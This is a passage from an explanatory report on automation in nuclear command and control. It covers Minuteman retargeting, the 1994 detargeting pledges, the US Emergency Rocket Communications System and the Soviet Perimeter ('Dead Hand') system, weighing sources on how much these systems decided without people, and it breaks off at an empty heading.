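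Software in the launch control centre then simulates the missile's flight. It uses the launcher's surveyed position, local gravity, the missile's weight and average winds over the target area to produce a set of constants valid only for that launcher and target. The centre encodes the constants and sends them to the silo. Each missile stores four sets of target data, and crews can update one set without changing the others.

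| Step | What people do | What machines do |
|---|---|---|
| Set the purpose | President, defense secretary and Joint Chiefs chairman issue guidance | Nothing |
| Select targets | Commands nominate, vet and select | Store intelligence; model how targets would respond |
| Match weapons to targets | Planners set the damage required and approve aim points | Calculate probabilities |
| Prepare the data | Specialists produce and verify them | Build and check databases |
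| Order a change | Headquarters issues the order | Carry the message to the console |
| Compute the path | Crew starts the process | Simulate the flight and calculate the constants |
| Load and confirm | Crews investigate any mismatch | Transmit, compare and store the data |

Nobody in the lower rows can realistically redo the machine's work by hand. An officer can confirm that the right order arrived and that the console accepted it, but not that several hundred numbers describe the right path. The crew has to trust the specialists who prepared the software's data and the software itself, which the Air Force must certify before use.

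The arrangement has caused little public argument, perhaps because a wrong target in a missile's memory does no harm before launch, and people can correct it until then. Horowitz and colleagues count targeting among the uses of automation that rest on mature technology, and observe that these uses often leave people in control of decisions before launch.

Faster retargeting also affects the people in the upper rows, though less visibly. When loading a target took a day, there was little point in choosing one in ten minutes. Now that loading takes minutes, the slow steps are vetting the target, estimating the damage and considering who lives nearby, and in a crisis commanders would be tempted to hurry them. Faster retargeting gives a president more options, including a smaller strike than the prepared ones, but it also allows an attack on a target that planners have barely examined.

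### Submarines and Russian missiles

Much less is public about retargeting submarine missiles. The US Navy's counterpart to REACT was the SLBM (submarine-launched ballistic missile) Retargeting System. Nuclear Companion reports that planning started in July 1985 and that the Navy began to deploy the system in October 2003. It gives no retargeting times, and they can't reliably be estimated from the Minuteman figures because a submarine's missiles are on board and need no long cable.

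In *Strategic Detargeting*, published in The Moscow Times, the Russian defence journalist Pavel Felgenhauer argues that the Soviet Union had a stronger reason than the United States to make its missiles flexible, because it had to plan for war with various combinations of four nuclear powers while American planners had one main opponent. He infers that Soviet missiles received their targets together with the launch signal. He overstates the contrast with the United States, however, by supposing that the Minuteman III had fixed targets that would take a while to change. The Command Data Buffer had made retargeting faster two decades earlier.

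Bruce Blair gave the most specific account of the Russian system in his testimony to Congress, published as *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting* (1997). According to Blair, a computer network called Signal-A let the Russian General Staff re-aim every silo-based missile from its wartime command posts with one order, in ten seconds. In his account, the order apparently goes straight to the missiles, whereas the US system passes a target change through a launch crew at the missile base.

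Equipo Nizkor's *Russian Strategic Missile Force new control system to retarget missiles instantly* (2015) reproduces a report by TASS, the Russian state news agency, in which an unnamed General Staff source says that a new system will retarget missiles "instantly" before launch. If Blair was right about the ten seconds, the gain in speed is small, and the system may be new in some other way.

Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, goes further, writing that the new system can target modern missiles in flight, including the land-based Topol-M and Yars and the submarine-launched Bulava, but not the older R-36 and UR-100. This would be a much bigger step than retargeting on the ground, because a missile would remain open to new instructions after launch. Ryabikhin doesn't explain how it would work, and the TASS source described retargeting only in the moments before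 launch, so that more limited claim is safer to accept.

### The 1994 pledges

On 14 January 1994, Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that they would detarget their strategic missiles by 30 May. They said the two countries would no longer operate their nuclear forces day to day "in a manner that presumes they are adversaries" (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1994). Britain and Russia made a similar pledge that February, as did China and Russia later that year and the United States and China in 1998.

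Missiles were detargeted in different ways. FAS's *Mutual Detargeting* reports that the US Trident missiles on submarines and the land-based Peacekeeper, since retired, held no target information. The Minuteman III could not be left without a target, because its older computer needs a constant reference for alignment, so the Air Force set it to points in the open ocean. Vladimir Kozin, then an arms control official in the Russian Foreign Ministry, said in The Moscow Times' *Nukes Without Targets* that these points were far from shipping lanes and fishing grounds. The Russian military put its missiles on what Blair calls a "zero flight plan".

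Blair told Congress that this changed almost nothing. The missiles kept their wartime targets in memory, alongside the empty plan, and the General Staff could restore them in ten seconds. A Russian missile launched by accident would automatically switch from the empty plan to its main wartime target, which might be Chicago, London or Beijing, while a US missile launched by mistake would land in the ocean.

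If Blair is right about the automatic switch, it would make sense to a designer who worried mainly about retaliation failing, because a missile that received a launch order without target data would still strike a useful target. This design favours positive control at the expense of negative control.

The evidence for the switch is thin, however. It rests on Blair's research, and Blair acknowledged that nobody outside Russia could be sure what its military had done, because the pledge included no means of checking. The article by Blair and colleagues and the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge* (1997) make the same claim, but both rely on Blair, so they add no independent support. Felgenhauer's guess conflicts with this claim. If Russian missiles received their targets only with the launch signal, a stray one would have had no wartime target to revert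 to. Blair's account is more reliable, though not certain, because it is more detailed and Felgenhauer's is openly an inference. Neither account necessarily applies to the missiles and control systems Russia has introduced since.

### Ten seconds and ten hours

Blair's ten seconds is the time to select a target from a short list that planners and computers prepared long before, while the ten hours for REACT is the time to load new targets across the whole force. Nuclear Companion says that the Command Data Buffer's 25 minutes and 20.5 hours applied to targets not already stored in the missile, and that choosing a stored one took seconds. Blair says that each Russian missile also stores several targets, and that US missiles can be re-aimed at Russia just as quickly.

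In an intermediate case, the missile's memory is empty but the data is ready nearby. Kozin wrote that officers could reload the computers of such missiles "in a matter of minutes", and FAS gives a range of seconds to minutes.

It is unclear which of these cases applied to US missiles after 1994. Blair testified that neither country removed wartime targets from its missiles' memories, but FAS's *Russian Reactions to Minimal Deterrence Study* describes the pledge as a promise not to store the other country's coordinates in the missiles at all. Blair's version would be technically easy for the Minuteman, because a missile with room for four sets of target data could hold an ocean point in one and wartime targets in the rest. The two descriptions conflict for Trident and Peacekeeper. Either way, the delay is too short to affect a deliberate attack.

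### What detargeting protects against

The pledge helps most if a missile launches through a technical fault. Neither country can order a missile in flight to destroy itself, as Blair and colleagues point out, so the target in its memory at launch determines where it lands. The pledge reduces the danger from US missiles if the official account of the ocean settings is correct, but its benefit for Russian missiles depends on whether Blair was right about the automatic switch. Supporters of the pledge considered such an accident highly unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association, while Blair warned that the danger was growing as Russia's control over its arsenal weakened.

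In an unauthorized launch, however, people who had got past the locks and codes could probably also restore a target. Blair thought this would be easy with US missiles.

Detargeting does not prevent a launch on false warning, because leaders who believed an attack was under way would order real targets restored when they ordered the launch. In January 1995, eight months after the pledge took effect, Russian radar crews took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible US missile, and Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated for the first time in an emergency. Blair and colleagues estimate that Russian procedures allowed less than 15 minutes from detecting an attack to sending the launch order. Restoring the targets would have taken about one percent of that time.

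Their alternative was to take missiles off alert in ways that take hours or weeks to undo. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush took 450 Minuteman II missiles off alert within days. Maintenance crews pinned a safety switch open in each silo, and crews would have had to return to every silo to reverse it. Removing the warheads would delay a launch for weeks, and satellites and inspectors could confirm the removal.

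These measures would give leaders time to find out that a warning was false, but would also remove the option to launch quickly, so Blair and colleagues expected strong resistance from people whose main fear was a surprise attack prepared in secret. Detargeting avoided that resistance because it left the ability to launch quickly intact. Russian military leaders made a similar point in 1994, declaring in a statement quoted by Felgenhauer that the readiness of their forces "remains adequate" and that national security had not suffered "in the least".

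### Detargeting as a political signal

Kozin defended the pledge but acknowledged that it was easy to reverse, since the officers would still be on duty and could reload their computers in minutes. But for the first time, the two countries would stop running their forces as if they were enemies, and he expected this to ease the psychological pressure on both sides. White House spokesman Mike McCurry later made a similar argument, calling detargeting "a confidence-building measure" in remarks carried by the Minnesota Daily in 1997.

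The governments made no provision for verification, so it was difficult for the promise to build confidence. Kozin thought verification was possible and described tamper-proof tags on each missile's computer that the other side could read by satellite link. This might have worked for silos and mobile launchers, but Kozin admitted that submerged submarines would be much harder.

The later pledges had even less effect on the missiles. In May 1997 Yeltsin appeared to promise to remove the warheads from missiles aimed at NATO countries. His aides quickly explained that he meant only to detarget them. The Jamestown Foundation pointed out that Russia already had such arrangements with the alliance's three nuclear powers, so the announcement added only the members without nuclear weapons. When the United States and China exchanged pledges the next year, US missiles had not been aimed at any country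 since 1994, according to a Pentagon briefing quoted in FAS's *Mutual Detargeting News*, so the new agreement required no change to them.

A signal like this can do some good between governments that are already becoming friendlier, but people may think it means more than it does. In March 1997 a House subcommittee heard witnesses on the Clinton administration's claim that no nuclear missiles were aimed at the United States. One witness, J. Michael Waller, set aside the technical questions in *Russian nuclear missile de-targeting and the presidential narrative* (1997) and addressed the claim as a matter of public policy. Blair objected that the two presidents had given the public a false impression of safety.

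Officials shared this confusion. Years later, Vasily Likhachyov, vice-chairman of a foreign affairs committee in the Russian parliament, said a proposal about US targets in Russia violated international law, citing the 1994 agreement. FAS, which had helped write the proposal, replied that the agreement had never stopped either country from planning strikes on the other. Both still had detailed plans, and close to 2,000 warheads were on alert.

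## How did the United States use rockets to broadcast launch orders?

From 1963 to 1991, the US Air Force kept a small set of rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads, so that it could still send launch orders if an attack cut the usual links. This was called the Emergency Rocket Communications System (ERCS). A crew would have recorded the launch order on a tape inside a rocket and fired the rocket into space. The transmitters would then have repeated the order to every bomber and launch control centre in their line of sight.

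Only the rocket's flight and the broadcast were automatic, though some accounts call the system autonomous. People had to issue the order, record it and launch the rocket, and the crews who heard the message had to check it and carry it out.

### An order that nobody receives

The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Emergency Rocket Communications System* explains that the Air Force wanted ERCS to send attack orders to its bombers and missiles even after it had lost both its ground-based and airborne command systems. The planners assumed that someone with authority had survived and given an order, so ERCS addressed a different danger from the death of the president.

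Telephone exchanges and radio masts are fixed targets, and telephone lines cannot reach a bomber in flight. Strategic Air Command chose ultra-high-frequency (UHF) radio for the new system. UHF signals travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth blocks them from receivers beyond the horizon. Raising the transmitter extends its range. An aircraft at 10 km has a horizon only about 360 km away, but a rocket can climb a hundred times higher. A rocket also needs no mast that an enemy could destroy beforehand. UHF does not penetrate seawater, so submerged submarines needed other links.

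### From trailers in Nebraska to silos in Missouri

Strategic Air Command issued its formal requirement for the system on 29 September 1961, according to FAS's *Emergency Rocket Communications System (ERCS)*. The contractor, Allied Signal, had a prototype ready within four months, according to *Radio Apocalypse* (2025), an article on the engineering website Hackaday. The Minuteman II missile that later carried the system did not exist yet, so engineers put the first transmitters on the Blue Scout Junior, a small rocket used for scientific flights. They launched one from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California on 31 May 1962.

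Jonathan's Space Report (2004), a newsletter by Jonathan McDowell, lists seven such test flights by the end of 1963, under the name Project Beanstalk. Strategic Air Command itself launched only the last of them, on 17 December 1963, according to the *Vandenberg AFB Minuteman Chronology 1960-1988* (2016). By then the rockets had been on duty for five months. FAS and the Air Force Historical Foundation's *On This Day in History* (2019) both date the command's acceptance of three launch sites, near the Nebraska towns of Wisner, West Point and Tekamah, to 11 July 1963.

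The War Zone's *This ICBM-Launched Satellite Could Transmit Nuclear Codes When Nothing Else Was Left* dates an initial capability to July 1962. Only one or two test flights had taken place by then, so 1963 is the safer date for a working system.

The Nebraska rockets stood on trailers above ground. Crews could in principle move them, but a rocket in the open was unlikely to survive a nearby nuclear explosion, a serious defect in a system meant to work after an attack. Strategic Air Command proposed using Minuteman missiles in silos as early as June 1962, about a week after the first test. According to the Vandenberg chronology, the first Minuteman test took place on 13 December 1966, and the payload transmitted its message properly before re-entry. The Minuteman version went on duty at Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri on 10 October 1967, and the Air Force shut down the Nebraska sites on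 1 December.

Sources differ on the number of Missouri missiles. The museum says there were six at first and up to 12 by the mid-1980s, while Hill Air Force Base's *ERCS System* gives ten from the start. The War Zone, using Air Force data, reports eight to ten on alert in any year from 1980 to 1990. The figures for the 1980s are compatible if a few of the equipped missiles were usually off alert.

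Using each of these missiles for broadcasts also left one fewer to strike targets. Parsch (2002), in *Boeing LEM-70 Minuteman ERCS*, an entry in an online directory of US rockets, suggests that the Air Force could have converted the missiles back to nuclear use at fairly short notice.

### What people did and what the rocket did

In the Minuteman version, a broadcast would have gone like this:

1. The president gives an order, and a command centre sends it out as an emergency action message. At least one working link has to bring the message to a crew that controls an ERCS missile.
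2. The crew checks that the message is genuine.
3. The commander reads the message into a telephone handset at a special console, letter by letter in the phonetic alphabet, and a tape in the missile's nose records it. The deputy checks the recording. If the commander has made a mistake, they record it again.
4. The crew launches the missile. Officers aboard a command aircraft could also do this.
5. About half a minute after the last rocket stage stops burning, the payload switches on, and two transmitters broadcast the tape over and over until the payload falls back to Earth. Nobody has to do anything at this stage.
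6. Bomber and missile crews who receive the message check it as they would any other, and act on it if it is genuine.

Published accounts conflict on when the broadcast began. According to Hill Air Force Base, the payload separated at the highest point of the flight and then transmitted. Hackaday says the same in one passage, but in another it says the broadcast began earlier, soon after the engines stopped. The earlier start must be right for at least some flights. Hackaday puts the whole flight at about 30 minutes, so a broadcast that began at the highest point could have lasted only about 15 minutes, but receivers in one test picked up the message for 22. The museum's figure of "up to 30 minutes" of broadcasting is probably a little high, since the engines burned for the first few minutes.

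According to Hackaday, the commander recorded the message on the rocket's tape only after a valid launch order had arrived. This helped negative control, because a rocket with no order on its tape could not broadcast one. Several less detailed accounts say that the rockets carried "prerecorded" orders, which could suggest that the missiles held launch orders during peacetime.

ERCS protected only the link between a surviving command post and the scattered forces. A rocket could pass on an order only after someone had received and recorded it, so ERCS would have had nothing to send if the president and every successor had died before giving one. Nobody could have launched the rockets if the attack had destroyed both the Missouri launch control centres and the command aircraft.

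### How far one rocket could reach

Geometry sets the limit on how many receivers could hear a rocket. A line from the rocket that just touches the Earth's surface marks the horizon. At the point of contact, the line meets the Earth's radius at a right angle. This makes a right triangle, with its longest side running from the centre of the Earth to the rocket. If R is the Earth's radius and h is the rocket's height, the angle at the Earth's centre is arccos(R/(R + h)). Multiplying that angle, in radians, by R gives the distance along the ground from the point beneath the rocket to the horizon:

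ground distance = R × arccos(R / (R + h))

*Ford MER-6 Blue Scout ERCS* (Parsch, 2002) lists an altitude of 1,000 km for the Blue Scout version. Earth's radius is 6,371 km, so the ratio of that radius to the rocket's distance from Earth's center is 6,371/7,371, or about 0.864. The arccosine of this ratio is 0.527 radians, which puts the horizon about 3,360 km along the ground from the point beneath the rocket.

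A circle of that radius covers about 7 percent of the Earth's surface. If the rocket had peaked above eastern Nebraska, the circle would have covered all 48 contiguous states, which lie within about 2,500 km of there. It would not have reached Hawaii or Europe. A bomber flying at 10 km could have picked up the signal up to about 360 km beyond the circle's edge, because the horizon is that far away at that altitude.

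Doubling a rocket's height from 1,000 km to 2,000 km extends the distance its signal reaches by only a third, to about 4,500 km. To cover forces overseas, planners therefore intended to send the rockets in different directions. Hackaday reports that the Minuteman version would have flown east and west, while the armed missiles flew north over the pole. Together, the rockets' signals were to reach forces from Western Europe to the middle of the Pacific.

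These distances are upper limits. The circle moves with the rocket, growing as it climbs and shrinking as it falls, so a receiver near the edge picks up only part of the broadcast. In test flights over the Pacific, the message was readable for 14 to 22 minutes. The tape could hold 90 seconds of speech, so even the longest message would have played in full about nine to fourteen times, giving crews several chances to fill in a letter they had missed. Engineers had protected the payload against the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions, but the tests could not show how well the signal would have carried during a nuclear war.

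### In what sense was it autonomous?

The War Zone describes ERCS as "essentially an autonomous nuclear launch code delivery system", and the Association of Air Force Missileers passed on a similar description to its members. The payload broadcast its message without human input, so the phrase is literally defensible under Scharre and Horowitz's simplest definition of autonomy, which a tape player on a loop also meets. But a reader who sees "autonomous" next to "nuclear launch" will probably imagine a machine that can start a war.

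One passage in the same article encourages this reading. It says that if the missile crews had been dead, "one would imagine" that equipment in their launch control centres would have received the code from the rocket and launched the missiles by itself. This guess doesn't match the published launch procedures, which require officers to turn keys. However, the passage also says that somebody would have had to make an "active decision" to use ERCS at all. *America's Cold War Doomsday Satellite*, a later retelling in The War Zone, leaves out the guess and states that a human had to initiate the launch.

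The Emergency Rocket Communications System (ERCS) was a relay that broadcast a copy of the message a person had put into it. Its payload could not choose or compose an order, and published accounts describe no equipment on board for detecting an attack.

### Why it drew little dispute

ERCS caused little public argument, probably because its most likely failures would have done little harm. If a rocket had failed, the order would have had to travel by whatever other links remained, as it would have without ERCS. If a rocket had launched by accident with no order on its tape, the crews below would have received nothing they could authenticate. A forged order would still have had to pass the crews' usual code check. ERCS therefore strengthened positive control while weakening negative control only slightly.

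The War Zone points out that nobody could recall the rocket once it had launched. If the president had cancelled a strike a few minutes later, the cancellation would have gone out while the rocket's recording was still repeating the original order. This would have mattered most for the bombers, which could still have turned back.

A launch might also have looked like an attack, because a radar operator would have struggled to tell a Minuteman carrying a radio from one carrying a warhead. Russian radar crews made a similar mistake with the Norwegian research rocket in 1995. This risk was small for ERCS, because the United States intended to launch the rockets together with armed missiles.

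### What replaced the rockets

The museum and Parsch both write that satellites made ERCS unnecessary. A communications satellite is already overhead when a war begins and can carry a new message at any time, including one that cancels the previous one. Each rocket could send only one recording on one flight. But the rockets were better protected, because they stayed in silos until needed, while a satellite follows a predictable orbit and an enemy might attack it first.

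Hackaday reports that by 1991 the extra route no longer seemed worth the expense of maintaining 1960s equipment. Strategic Air Command was already planning the shutdown that spring. The rockets went off alert with the rest of the Minuteman II force on 27 September, and by the end of October the Air Force had removed the last ten payloads.

### Why the rockets were never connected to sensors

The United States had satellites and radars that could detect a nuclear attack, as well as rockets that could broadcast an order to retaliate. It could have connected them so that signs of an attack would start the broadcast, but Borrie writes in Boulanin's volume that the country never did so "out of fear of accidents that might lead to nuclear catastrophe".

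The published accounts of ERCS support the first part of that claim, since in all of them a person had to start the launch. The evidence for the motive is weaker, because Borrie's source is a 2009 *Wired* article about the Soviet system, not a US planning document. Fear of accidents is a plausible motive, since US warning systems had produced serious false alarms. But the United States may also have felt less need for such a connection. It had missile submarines at sea and aircraft that could launch the silo missiles, so it had good reason to expect some officer to survive and pass on an order.

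Sending the order automatically might not have required much technical change to the rocket. Engineers could have recorded an order in advance, then added sensors to detect nuclear explosions and a rule for what to do if contact with the leadership was lost. The rocket would still have been a relay, but the decision to send the order would have passed to the people who wrote the rule. Soviet engineers also built command rockets, and people disagree about how much of that decision was automated in the surrounding system.

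## How much could the Soviet Perimeter system decide by itself?

The Soviet Perimeter system could detect nuclear explosions and send a launch order by rocket, but it probably could not order retaliation without people. Soviet leaders had to authorize its use in advance, and officers in a bunker had to act before the rockets would fly. After that, machines did more than in the American ERCS, because the Soviet command rockets could apparently launch missiles directly instead of sending a message to crews.

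Soviet engineers also designed a version that needed no officers. Two former officials said it entered service, while the engineer who claimed to have designed it said it never did. Much of the confusion comes from people using the name "Dead Hand" for both versions.

### How Soviet launch orders travelled

In the 1950s the Soviet Union stored its nuclear warheads away from the missiles and bombers that would carry them, so if an order had come, specialists would have had to fetch the warheads and fit them. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that the order would have travelled down the ordinary chain of command by cable or radio, with codes for units to check against ones they already held. The weapons did not yet have coded locks, but storing the warheads separately made them difficult to launch.

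Silo missiles ended this separation in the second half of the 1960s. They could launch quickly only if the warhead was already in place, so missile crews took custody of armed weapons. Orders still went over general-purpose military links, and planners assumed a crisis would leave enough time to send them.

Rival missile designers then argued over what to build next, in a dispute known as the "small civil war". A commission the government appointed to settle it recommended that the country plan to absorb an attack and then retaliate. Planners considered launch on warning around this time and rejected it.

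The chosen strategy depended on communications that could survive a nuclear attack, and the existing ones were poor. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had chaired a scientific committee of the rocket forces, recalled calculating that the Soviet Union could launch only 2 percent of its missiles after a full-scale attack. The rocket forces' research institute estimated 10 percent.

Andrian Danilevich, a General Staff planner from 1964 to 1990, described the response in an interview collected by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*. Engineers first worked on preventing unauthorized launches. They then turned to "the opposite question" of how to guarantee an authorized one, automated the transmission of orders over several channels, and finally added the command rockets. According to Podvig, their standard was that an unauthorized launch should be about as unlikely as a catastrophic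 collision with a large asteroid.

### A launch order in two parts

Under the procedure that resulted, Soviet leaders had to act twice before any missile would launch. Podvig describes the sequence:

1. The early-warning system raises an alarm. Once officers at the General Staff's command centre have validated it, they call the country's leaders over a secure network named Kavkaz.
2. If the leaders agree, they send a "preliminary command" from portable terminals, the Soviet version of the president's briefcase. In peacetime the system is physically unable to carry out a launch order. The preliminary command makes it able to, but launches nothing.
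3. The General Staff waits for proof of an attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
4. The leaders decide whether to send the launch order. They might choose not to, for instance if a single missile had arrived and they took it for an accident.

The call probably included the general secretary of the Communist Party, the minister of defence and the chief of the General Staff. Podvig is almost certain that the general secretary, unlike a US president, could not order a launch alone.

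This procedure lets leaders respond to a warning without committing to a war. But they must survive the first explosions, because they give the launch order only afterwards. If an attack killed them after the preliminary command, the forces would be ready but nobody would be left to order the launch.

Perimeter was meant to fill that gap by connecting a reserve command post to rockets that could transmit the order if the ordinary links were damaged or destroyed. In an interview with Daily Kos (2009), the journalist David Hoffman traced the idea to the late 1970s, when Soviet leaders came to fear a decapitation strike as NATO prepared to put Pershing II missiles in Europe. Vitalii Kataev, a former adviser on arms to the party's Central Committee, said design work on the command rockets began in the mid-1960s. Both dates could be right if engineers first built the rockets as a backup link and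 the fear of decapitation later gave them a larger role.

### The exercise of November 1984

On 13 November 1984, US intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles launched 40 minutes apart in what looked like a routine test. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) identified the launches as an exercise of the whole retaliation system, based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. He wrote that US officials had confirmed key details.

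The exercise began when the General Staff sent an activating message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a special radio station near Moscow. The message contained part of the code needed to unlock the missiles, so the station needed it to compose a working launch order. The station then radioed the order to a command rocket at Kapustin Yar, a test site in southern Russia. The rocket was an SS-20, normally a medium-range nuclear missile, carrying a transmitter. It flew within radio range of the SS-18 missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order from space. One SS-18 launched from its silo towards a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula, in Russia's far east.

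If Blair is right, the exercise showed that an order could pass from a radio station through a rocket to a missile in its silo. It could not test how the system would have behaved in a war, because the General Staff started the sequence deliberately and there were no nuclear explosions for the sensors to detect.

Blair says the command rockets transmit during a 30-minute flight, but the SS-18 launched 40 minutes after the rocket did. If both figures are accurate, the missile left its silo about ten minutes after the broadcast ended. A built-in delay or some work by people at the silo might explain the gap. Or the 30 minutes may describe a different command rocket, since the operational ones Blair lists were hidden in SS-17 silos and on SS-25 trucks. His statement that local crews took no part depends on the interviews, because tracking the two launches could not have shown what the crews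 were doing.

### What had to happen before the rockets flew

The preliminary command authorized the reserve command post to issue a launch order only if sensors confirmed nuclear explosions and the post established that it had lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. Podvig takes these conditions partly from a 2003 book by Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on communications for the Soviet rocket forces. Hoffman told Daily Kos that three or four duty officers in a bunker would have worked through a checklist of three conditions.

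| Step | Who or what acts | If the step does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Authorize the bunker in advance | **People:** the leaders send the preliminary command | The bunker cannot issue a launch order |
| Confirm nuclear explosions | Machines: sensors detect them | The officers wait |
| Establish that the leaders and General Staff are out of contact | Machines register the break | The leaders keep the decision |
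| Launch the command rockets | **People:** the duty officers | The rockets stay where they are |
| Pass the order to the missiles | Machines: the rockets broadcast it | The missiles do not launch by this route |

Some accounts add a waiting period. Nicholas Thompson's 2009 article in *Wired*, which relied heavily on Yarynich, put it at probably 15 minutes to an hour. In his account, the wait applied while the line to the General Staff still worked. If the wait ended without further signs of attack, the system would shut itself down, on the assumption that officials were alive. If the line was not working, authority passed to the bunker immediately. Neither Podvig's list of conditions nor Blair's description includes a wait, so this detail is less certain than the rest.

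The conditions guard against different errors. A broken cable would not set off the explosion sensors, and an earthquake would not produce a flash of light or radiation. In peacetime, even both faults together would not cause a launch, because the leaders would not have sent the preliminary command. The protection is weaker in a crisis, when the leaders may already have sent that command. If a nuclear weapon then exploded by accident near Moscow and cut the links, all three conditions might be met without an attack. A general secretary might have held back after a single explosion, but the officers in the bunker would have had to decide whether to do so with almost no information.

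The officers were therefore in the loop, but Podvig writes that the extent of their autonomy is unknown. Unlike American missile crews, they would have received no final order and would have had to conclude from the checklist that it was time to launch.

### Former insiders disagree

Most of the first-hand testimony comes from a study that BDM, a Pentagon contractor, completed in 1995. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, the interviewers reached former senior defence officials during the Soviet Union's last days. Four of those who discussed a Dead Hand contradicted one another in interviews in 1992 and 1993. The table also includes accounts that Yarynich and Blair gave elsewhere.

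| Witness | Position | Was a fully automatic trigger in service? |
|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin | Senior officer in charge of the rocket forces' control systems | Yes, but switched on only in a crisis |
| Vitalii Kataev | Central Committee adviser on arms | Yes; leaders release it, then sensors launch the rockets |
| Viktor Surikov | Missile engineer who said he and his staff designed the trigger | No; the military rejected it |
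| Andrian Danilevich | General Staff planner | No; it was too dangerous |
| Valery Yarynich | Rocket forces colonel who worked on communications | No; officers in the bunker had to act |
| Bruce Blair, in 1993 | American researcher who interviewed Russian insiders | Nearly; a small team performed mechanical steps |

Korobushin made the boldest claim, telling Hines and colleagues in December 1992 that Russia had a system in place that would launch all its remaining missiles even if every leader and command centre had been destroyed. He said a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger the command rockets without anyone pushing a button. When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake could set the system off, Korobushin answered only that it was off and was meant to be activated in a crisis.

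Kataev described a similar design in 1993. Someone at the centre would lift a block, and automatic triggers attached to each command rocket would take over, responding to light, ground shock, radiation or changes in air density. Each rocket would then transmit to its own group of missile silos.

Surikov told Hines and colleagues that he had presented the trigger to the head of his institute and to the party secretary for military industry, who both approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then ended the project by turning it down, apparently after becoming chief of the General Staff in September 1984. Surikov said that Akhromeev did so on the advice of Korobushin, the same general who had told the interviewers that the system was in service.

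Danilevich appears to contradict himself in his interview. He first told Hines and colleagues that, after seismic activity registered a massive hit, a rocket would give a signal "for the automatic use of the remaining nuclear weapons." But when Hines asked directly about systems like Dead Hand, Danilevich called them "a dangerous business" that could cause an accidental nuclear war, and said that the Soviet Union had rejected the idea. His first statement may describe the evidence needed before a launch and the automatic relay after it, leaving out the person in between.

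### Was the automatic version ever fielded?

The weight of the evidence is against a fully automatic Perimeter. Podvig reports that Soviet documents describe the automatic mode as an idea discussed in the 1980s that did not win enough support among the leaders. According to these documents, the system never operated in that mode. The documents are better evidence than memories recorded years later, and they agree with Surikov and Danilevich. Hoffman told Daily Kos that the Soviet Union had dropped a fully automatic plan because it was too risky.

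The two positive accounts also have weaknesses. Korobushin spoke in Kataev's office with Kataev taking part, so the two men's statements are not fully independent. Hines and colleagues acknowledge that they could not always separate their subjects as they wished. Korobushin also brought up Dead Hand when asked about a 1980 US directive that reportedly put Soviet leaders among the targets, and said the directive would have been "futile". A general making that point has a motive to present the system as unstoppable.

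Kataev's testimony is weaker on this point than it first appears. When Hines asked whether "the missiles" were operational by 1981, Kataev said they definitely were by the early 1980s. That answer confirms the command rockets, whose existence no witness disputed, but it doesn't show that the automatic triggers were connected to them.

The accounts also place the sensors differently. In Kataev's design, each command rocket has its own trigger, which leaves no obvious place for a duty officer. In Blair's account, the sensors send their signals to one radio station with a team inside. The simplest explanation is that Kataev and Surikov were describing the project that the military rejected, while Blair, Yarynich and Hoffman were describing the system it built. In Boulanin's volume, John Borrie also distinguishes Dead Hand from Perimeter.

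Blair's phrase "totally automated" is probably too strong. In the same sentence, he mentions a small team that had to be present. If its members could decline to carry out their steps, they had a veto, whether or not the designers intended one. The *Independent* reported at the time that other specialists, consulted by the *New York Times*, considered the theory unlikely but by no means impossible.

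The idea that Perimeter could launch without any human decision still persists. RAND calls Dead Hand, as Perimeter is also known, an automated system that permits a launch "without oversight or real-time commands from national leadership". That description could apply either to a machine that acts alone or to a system in which officers in a bunker order the launch after their leaders have died.

The evidence for how much the officers decided is weaker than the evidence that the rockets existed. Yarynich was an important source for Thompson and also spoke to Hoffman, so agreement between Thompson and Hoffman counts for less than agreement between two independent witnesses. Podvig nevertheless concludes from the documents that someone in the chain of command would have had to assess the situation, even with the leadership out of contact.

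### A way to avoid launching on a warning

Yarynich told Thompson that Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders in a crisis. With it switched on, a leader who saw a possible attack on a screen could wait instead of launching on warning. A false warning would then pass without a launch, and retaliation from the bunker would still be possible if the attack was real.

Korobushin told Hines and colleagues that satellites could detect a US launch about 30 minutes before impact, but that the military did not treat the attack as confirmed until radar picked it up about 14 minutes before impact. He said that sending the order to all launch sites took 13 seconds and preparing the missiles took 60. That left nearly 13 minutes to decide, and less if the US missiles came from nearby. Warnings could also be false, as in September 1983, when Soviet satellites gave warning of American missiles that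 did not exist.

The two-part procedure fits this purpose well. The preliminary command is not a launch order, so Podvig reasons that leaders could have sent it on a doubtful warning, giving the bunker its authority, and then waited to see whether explosions followed.

Korobushin, however, said that the main objective of the wider command system was to launch as soon as sensors detected an attack, and asked why else the country would have spent billions of roubles on such fast communications. Podvig accepts that the system made this technically possible, but finds that Soviet planners considered launching on warning extremely risky and that the standard procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions. Fast communications would have been useful under either plan. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union also began preparing to retaliate after the first explosions but before the last, and an order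 sent in that interval would have had to travel quickly.

Planners who expected some weapons to survive an attack had another reason to resist full automation, because someone in a bunker could then take a few minutes to decide. Danilevich told Hines and colleagues that mobile missiles and submarines were a reserve that an enemy practically could not destroy, and that a tenth of the original force would be enough to cause unacceptable damage. Podvig cites a Soviet document in which only about 15 percent of mobile launchers were assumed to survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

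Perimeter may have done less in practice than in theory to keep Soviet leaders from launching too soon. The theory assumes that they trusted the system with their country's last chance to retaliate, and no published account records a Soviet leader choosing to wait because of it. Leaders also had to switch it on at the most dangerous moment of a crisis, when a mistake in the bunker would have been hardest to correct.

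### Why keep it secret?

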